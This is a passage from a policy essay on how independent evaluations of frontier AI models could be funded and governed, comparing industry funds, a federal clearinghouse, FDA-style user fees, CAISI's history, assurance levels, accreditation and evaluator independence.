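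Random re-measurement should carry over best to AI evaluation, because a second team can test the same frozen checkpoint, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. In Gujarat, the re-measurement cost about $180 per plant each year, and doing the audits properly cost another $400.

Evaluators should earn any bonus for accuracy only after they and the checking team have compared transcripts and explained any difference in their results. If the bonus depended only on matching the checking team, an evaluator who correctly found that a model can take over a network would lose the bonus when the checking team tried less hard and found that the model cannot.

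### An industry fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The contribution would rise automatically as companies built more data centres.

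The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money, for example by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would run the new fund with advice from industry and civil society, which would reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to set minimum requirements for evaluators, replace a company's evaluator after a fixed period, and give evaluators a protected way to report interference.

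The fund would stop any single developer from rewarding a favourable report. However, all the contributors would benefit from mild results, and together they could cut their payments or fill the fund's board with sympathetic members. Long commitments would make it harder to cut payments, especially if companies paid several years in advance. The board would also need a majority with no ties to the contributors.

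Capital expenditure is an imperfect basis for the fee because a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital expenditure, while the company it rents from has a great deal. Basing the fee on total spending on AI computing, whether bought or rented, would treat the two more equally, but someone would have to check the companies' figures.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls on Congress to create a federal clearinghouse. It would collect fees from companies that opt in and use part of the money to help new auditing firms enter the market. It would also accredit and oversee auditors, and assign them to companies so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

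The Federation says AI safety claims still depend entirely on tests by the companies or by suppliers they choose. This leaves out CAISI and UK AISI, but it fairly describes much private evaluation. The proposal is closer to the Gujarat reforms than the industry fund is, because it would put the assignment and payment of evaluators under public authority.

A federal body may not be independent enough. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it would leave the technical work to private auditors and limit the government to oversight. That protects the tests, but an administration could still influence them by accrediting friendly auditors or assigning a weak auditor to a difficult company. Publishing the accreditation criteria and assigning auditors by public lottery would make this easier to detect.

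The opt-in fee is another weakness, since a company that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out. Congress could make joining worthwhile by letting a clearinghouse audit satisfy several legal duties. Insurers could also offer lower premiums to companies that join. Koivula and Tlaie point out that these discounts will be hard to calculate, because a serious AI failure could harm many customers in many countries at the same time.

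The policy non-profit Fathom favours a market instead. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety goals and licenses competing organisations to verify that AI systems meet them. Developers opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. Competition could bring more people and better methods into a small field. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, told CNBC that government oversight is essential because verifiers that depend on developers for revenue may otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". The Gujarat case shows that certification alone does not remove this danger. Such a market would be safer if the government, or a clearinghouse, chose each developer's verifier.

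### What drug companies pay

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged for reviewing new medicines since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. In the 2025 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data, and about $400,000 a year for each approved product that the law covers. Annual fees provide 80 per cent of the planned fee income and application fees the rest, so the agency can keep its reviewers even when few applications arrive.

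Some features of the FDA's drug review system would suit AI testing. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot choose its reviewer. The FDA may collect fees only if Congress keeps the agency's public funding above a set minimum, which makes it harder for lawmakers to replace public money with industry money.

Critics object that the fees give companies influence over their regulator. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates goals with the industry, including how quickly it will review applications. The companies therefore have a say in how much time reviewers get. A public body that tests AI could reduce this influence by setting the minimum time for a test before it negotiates any fee.

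The biggest difference is that companies need the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States. They pay the agency's fees because a well-staffed agency can decide sooner. AI developers can release a model without such approval, so a voluntary fee has to buy them something else of value. The FDA also relies mainly on trials that companies run and pay for, while a joint regime would have to pay for its own measurements.

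### Dividing a bill of $24 million

An invented example shows how the method of payment affects the stability of a joint evaluation regime. Fixed costs are $12 million a year, and testing one model in one round costs $0.5 million. Three developers enter two models each and two enter one each, for a total of eight models. With three rounds a year, the tests cost 8 × 3 × $0.5 million, or $12 million, which brings the annual total to $24 million. If the five developers each built their own regime, they would spend $72 million in total to run the same number of tests, because each would pay the fixed costs separately.

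If one of the developers with two models leaves, testing costs fall by $3 million but fixed costs stay the same, so the total falls only to $21 million.

| Method | Yearly bill with one model | Yearly bill with two models | Bills after the departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | $5.25 million each |
| Shares in proportion to models | $3 million | $6 million | $3.5 million or $7 million |
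| Public body pays the fixed costs | $1.5 million | $3 million | Unchanged |

With equal shares, the departing developer stops paying $4.8 million, and the other four have to cover $1.8 million of that. If another developer with two models then left, the last three would pay $6 million each. The rising bills could lead more of them to leave. Shares based on the number of models are fairer to small developers but have the same weakness, because the fixed costs still fall on whoever remains.

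If a public body pays the fixed costs, each developer pays only for its own tests, and if one leaves, the others' bills stay the same. The regime would also keep its tasks and core staff, so it could test that developer's models again if the developer returned. The fixed costs, $12 million a year, cover tasks and baselines that serve the public, and a public body that owns them can decide what to measure. These are reasons to spend taxpayers' money on the regime even though it would also help very wealthy companies.

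The $12 million cost exceeds CAISI's whole appropriation for the 2026 fiscal year. Three governments could each pay $4 million, though any of them might withdraw after an election. A compulsory levy on large developers would protect taxpayers, and it would also protect the budget because a company could not avoid the levy by leaving the tests. The levy would require legislation that sends the money directly to the regime, so that the government could not spend it on something else.

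How the fee is set also affects which models developers enter. With equal shares, an extra model adds $1.5 million to the total but only $0.3 million to its developer's bill, so developers have little reason to leave a model out. If developers pay for each model, an extra one costs its developer the full $1.5 million. That is a small sum for a large company, but it gives a developer an excuse to withhold an internal model it would rather not have tested. The public body should therefore choose the models and send the bill afterwards.

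## Institutions that can keep a regime going

Even a well-funded regime can fail if one organisation holds too many of its jobs or if any job is left unfilled. A lasting regime has at least seven jobs to assign.

| Job | What the holder does | Keep it apart from | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the definitions | Approves and revises definition sheets and thresholds | Ruling on individual models | Nobody else would be placed to notice a badly set threshold |
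| Keeping held-out tasks | Stores and replaces tasks, and records who has seen them | Developers | A developer could train its models on them |
| Running tests | Tests models and explains the results | Accrediting evaluators | Evaluators could approve themselves or shut out rivals |
| Accrediting evaluators | Checks their competence and independence, and suspends those that fall short | Developers | They could approve only lenient evaluators |
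| Settling disputes | Rules on access, redactions and scoring | Both parties to the dispute | Each would favour its own side |
| Publishing | Releases results on a fixed date | Triggering action | Whoever has to act may want to delay an awkward result |
| Triggering action | Restricts a model or demands safeguards | Running tests | Testers might adjust a result to bring about or avoid the consequence |

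The powers that most need to be held by different institutions are publishing results and acting on them. A government that controls publication can keep a bad result secret, which lets it avoid having to restrict a valuable product or explain why it did nothing. The next most important powers to separate are setting definitions and making rulings, and Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a part in both.

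Some older systems successfully combine testing, publishing results and setting standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes how the US road safety agency does all three for cars, using crash tests. This works partly because cars are on public sale, so insurers can run their own crash tests. Outsiders can't check results this way when a model is unreleased or the test tasks are secret.

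Too much separation between the people who write evaluations and those who run them also causes problems. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators may need to know in detail how a test was built before they can interpret its results. The two groups should therefore work closely together, even if they have different employers.

### Who should write the tests

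Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop an evaluation: a public institute does it alone, the institute works with contractors, an outside group does it with a grant, or the AI company does it. To choose among them, they first ask who has the skills, security clearances, model access and money the work needs. Among those who do, they then ask who would be fastest, who is independent enough, and whether a public body could tell if the finished test did not work.

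One proposal would have public institutes test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because this may require classified information and deep access to the model. To study whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology, it recommends funding several outside groups and perhaps also requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify. It recommends the same approach for cyber tests that only need to query a model from outside.

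Running a study with novices is expensive, as the virus-production trial showed, so a grant for the design alone would achieve little. The memo assumes that such a study would be relatively cheap to develop, which may be true of the design.

Thurnherr and colleagues also want public institutes to negotiate model access on behalf of outside evaluators. An evaluator would then have less reason to please the developer, and the institute would see the contracts. The memo warns, however, that public institutes could become a "single point of failure" if they lost their funding, and recommends building a varied group of evaluators with several sources of funding.

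### The proposal for an EU taskforce

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose a standing body of vetted experts within the institutions of the EU AI Act. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) It would publish standards for four qualities of an evaluation:

- Internal validity: the result is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method.
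- External validity: the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test.
- Reproducibility: the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- Portability: other institutions can run the test on their own systems without much extra engineering.

The taskforce would also approve outside evaluators, review them periodically, and audit the methods and results of tests by developers, the AI Office and others. It would not run the main tests itself, which is sensible. But because it would both write the standards and judge how well they were applied, someone else would have to look for faults in the standards.

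Where the taskforce sits affects its independence. Members of the Act's Scientific Panel must be independent of industry. The Advisory Forum can include industry experts and has a permanent member from CEN, a European standards body with ties to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The panel is better suited to approve evaluators, because developers should have no vote on who tests them. The forum could still comment on draft standards.

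Paskov and colleagues suggest updating the standards every twelve months or after a qualified alert. If cyber time horizons kept growing at their recent rate, they would increase nearly sixfold in a year, so the alerts would matter more than the annual update. Paskov and colleagues also acknowledge that the taskforce might not match industry salaries, that its procedures might be slow, and that its standards might discourage new evaluators or create a false sense of security.

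### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The history of the US AI Safety Institute shows which parts of a public body survive political change. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

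Much of the technical work continued. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were renegotiated but stayed in place, and testing went on. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, still headed the centre's AI safety work in 2026. The centre also kept publishing assessments for about a year.

NIST's AI Safety Consortium, set up in 2024 to gather advice from companies and universities, grew to about 280 members and was renamed in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it will keep some of its previous work and have six task groups, including one on evaluation science and one on chemical and biological security. But NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is hard to tell how much it had done.

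Later decisions did more serious damage. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. In June, officials stopped the publication of assessments.

The centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is consistent with an order Trump signed in September. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National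 Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The centre kept testing models, but this did not give it much influence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted foreign access in June, but that its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. No law obliges officials or companies to act on its results.

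A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. The centre received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but the decisions that weakened it in 2026 did not require abolishing it. To prevent similar decisions, Congress would also have to give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish results by a set date or give a written reason for withholding them.

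Britain's institute is larger and better connected than CAISI. Estimates put the British institute's budget at almost six to about eight times CAISI's. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Such ties help its findings reach people who can act on them, but could also make it more vulnerable if a future government disliked those findings.

### The Network's change of name

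The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members. Its mission statement described them as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the launch also covered risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images.

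In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network's members replaced "safety institutes" in its name with a reference to measurement, evaluation and science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would become the Network's coordinator and help shape its work, but mentions no power over other members.

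All ten members stayed, and work on evaluation methods continued, leading to the points of agreement and the guidance published in 2026. Joint testing seems to have stopped, since all three exercises took place before the change.

The narrower focus probably helped keep the members together, since they can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on why. The British announcement presents the work as a way to build public trust in AI. NIST says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. But a network built on measurement alone has no agreed response to an alarming result.

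### Four designs compared

The main candidates for running a regime are a public institute, an industry body, an association of independent evaluators and an international network.

| Design | Independence | Expertise | Access | Legal power | Resistance to political change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute, such as UK AISI | High from developers, low from its own government | High, including security information | By agreement, often with safeguards off | Usually none, though the EU AI Office can demand access | Low unless law protects its leadership, budget and publications |
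| Industry body: Frontier Model Forum | Low, because its members are developers | High on members' own systems | Depends on what members share | None | High after elections, low if large members leave |
| Association of evaluators: AI Evaluator Forum | High if members limit money from developers | High, but few people | Each evaluator negotiates its own | None | High towards governments, but dependent on donors and developers |
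| International network | High from any one company, mixed from governments | Uneven between members | Through its members | None of its own | Moderate: one member can fall silent while others continue |

An industry body is well placed to draft definitions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST to add separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI to its planned standard for testing and evaluation, and offered four reports on Forum members' practices as a starting point. But the Forum should not make the final decision on definitions, because its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets developers decide when an assessment is appropriate.

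The AI Evaluator Forum's strength is its rules of conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that its AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on results. But an association cannot credibly accredit its own members, because members would be judging colleagues and keeping out competitors.

A workable regime would therefore combine the designs. The international network could be responsible for the definitions, which industry and evaluators would draft. Public institutes in at least two countries could hold copies of the secret tasks. Institutes and independent evaluators could both run tests, while a separate body accredited them and settled disputes. Each tester would publish its own results, and governments would decide how to respond.

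Having two publishers can greatly reduce the chance of a year without results. Suppose each of two institutes has a 10 per cent chance of being stopped from publishing in any year. With only one institute, the chance of at least one year without results over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With two, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent, if the risks are independent. They are not fully independent, because the United States can restrict British access to American models. An institute in a third country would not remove that risk, so developers should also agree by contract to give each tester the same checkpoint.

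### Assurance levels

Once the jobs are divided up, a regime still has to settle how thorough the work must be. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by 48 contributors led by Miles Brundage, describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit's level indicates how much confidence its conclusions deserve, not how dangerous the company is, so an audit at the highest level could find that a company is taking serious risks.

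| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasibility as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
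| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view inside key systems, internal documents, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
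| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several teams, tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

Auditors at AAL-1 largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, for instance by repeating a sample of the company's evaluations, and they check that the model they tested is the one the company uses.

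AAL-4 would require special hardware and cryptographic records that can prove how a company used its computing power, even if the company tried to cheat. This technology does not yet exist in a usable form. The paper suggests that countries might eventually need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and its dates for both depend on significant investment starting soon. Several contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but their estimates of what auditors can currently do are fairly modest.

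Recent evaluations fall at the low end of the AAL scale. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, which was too short even for AAL-1. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where it interviewed staff and used internal data. That work had several features of AAL-2 but examined only one question.

The paper very tentatively estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Three AAL-1 rounds a year at five developers would therefore cost $4.5 million to $9 million. A cheaper plan would be to run the common capability tests at AAL-1 every few months and examine each company at AAL-2 once a year. The paper recommends a similar pattern, with periodic reviews for slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

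### Accreditation and the testing laboratory

Someone has to decide who is competent to carry out these audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accrediting both individuals and organisations, with separate endorsements for subjects such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and capability evaluation. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would help train newcomers.

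Testing laboratories in fields such as food safety already work in a similar way. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for their competence and impartiality. A national accreditation body assesses a laboratory against it for a stated list of tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water cannot claim to be accredited for pesticides. The standard also requires laboratories to estimate their uncertainty and to compare results with other laboratories where such comparisons are available. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that run the comparisons.

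An AI regime could copy three of these rules. It could accredit evaluators for particular kinds of test, so that a team skilled in network attacks would not automatically qualify for biology. It could make accreditation conditional on regular blind comparisons, in which evaluators test the same checkpoint without seeing one another's results. Finally, an organisation that does not compete with the evaluators could prepare and score the comparisons.

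Accrediting AI evaluators would differ from accrediting laboratories in two ways. Laboratories can often check a method against a reference material whose composition is known, but nobody has a model whose true ability to attack networks is known. Accreditation could therefore confirm that an evaluator runs a test carefully, but not that the test predicts real danger. Laboratory methods can also stay in use for years, whereas an AI test may be obsolete within one. Accreditors would therefore have to assess how well evaluators build and replace tests, as well as how well they follow a fixed procedure.

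Financial auditing adds a check on the auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar non-profit for AI. Government would approve its standards, and the body could inspect audits, have a second auditor repeat them and withdraw auditors' accreditation. To prevent capture, many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would be able to appoint and remove members. Because legislation may take years, the paper also proposes independent watchdogs that would report in the meantime on whether different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence.

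### What resident bank examiners show

American regulators station examiners at the largest banks for long periods. These examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, and because they stay, they can notice gradual changes that a visiting team would miss. An evaluation regime could get the same benefit by embedding a small permanent team of evaluators at each developer, including between rounds.

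Embedded evaluators on long postings could also become too deferential to the developer, especially if they share an office with people they like and respect. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision and found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating team leaders every few years would help, as would having colleagues outside the company review the evaluators' conclusions.

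Evaluators have a much weaker position than bank examiners, because an AI developer can end their contract or let it expire, while a bank cannot lawfully remove its examiners. Examiners' reports are confidential by law, so bank examination offers no model for publishing findings. Banks also report their capital under common rules, which makes them easier to compare than AI companies.

### Dependence on developers and movement of staff

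Evaluators can depend on developers for money, access or future jobs. Auditing rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. These limits are hard to apply to frontier AI. An evaluator paid equally by five developers would get 20 per cent of its fees from each, and would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 per cent. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a higher limit may be necessary, or auditors could also serve other kinds of clients.

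An evaluator such as METR takes no payment for risk assessments but depends on the companies' cooperation, so a limit on fees does not help it. Public institutes could reduce this dependence by negotiating access for evaluators, as Thurnherr and colleagues propose. Developers could also promise not to sue evaluators or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this kind of legal protection, provided it does not leave both auditor and developer free of liability for harm.

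Staff movement is harder to restrict because the field is small. Many of the best evaluators have worked for a developer, and some still own shares in one. The paper recommends waiting periods for people moving in either direction and would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. Someone who recently left a developer could still help as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. American law already bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator.

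Written rules would also protect evaluators from arbitrary exclusion. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed Burns from CAISI after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. A published waiting period would have made his eligibility clear before he took the job. Such rules will matter more if governments rely on temporary staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and many of them will presumably come from the companies it tests and return there.

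### When a developer withdraws

Withdrawal is the greatest threat to a voluntary regime, because a developer expecting a bad result has the most to gain from leaving. METR let developers leave its pilot silently, which was reasonable for a first attempt because it lowered the risk of joining. A standing regime could end that option when testing starts, so that no company could learn its results and then leave without a record of its participation.

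Once a company has left, the report on each later round should name it and give the date it left. Evaluators should label its earlier results as expired once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They could still test its public products, which would at least show a minimum level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. For capability thresholds, the cautious reading of a missing result is "not ruled out", because a refusal to be tested doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

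These measures affect a company's reputation but may not persuade it to return. As the paper suggests, governments could add a financial incentive by buying AI for hospitals or defence only from developers that take part. This would have little effect on a company that sells nothing to governments or keeps its best models for internal use, so only a legal duty would reliably cover every developer.

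Public bodies can withdraw too, so members should agree in advance that if one of them leaves or stops publishing, the others keep the tasks, the records and the right to publish joint results. A returning or new institute can then link its results to the earlier series, if developers have kept the old checkpoints.
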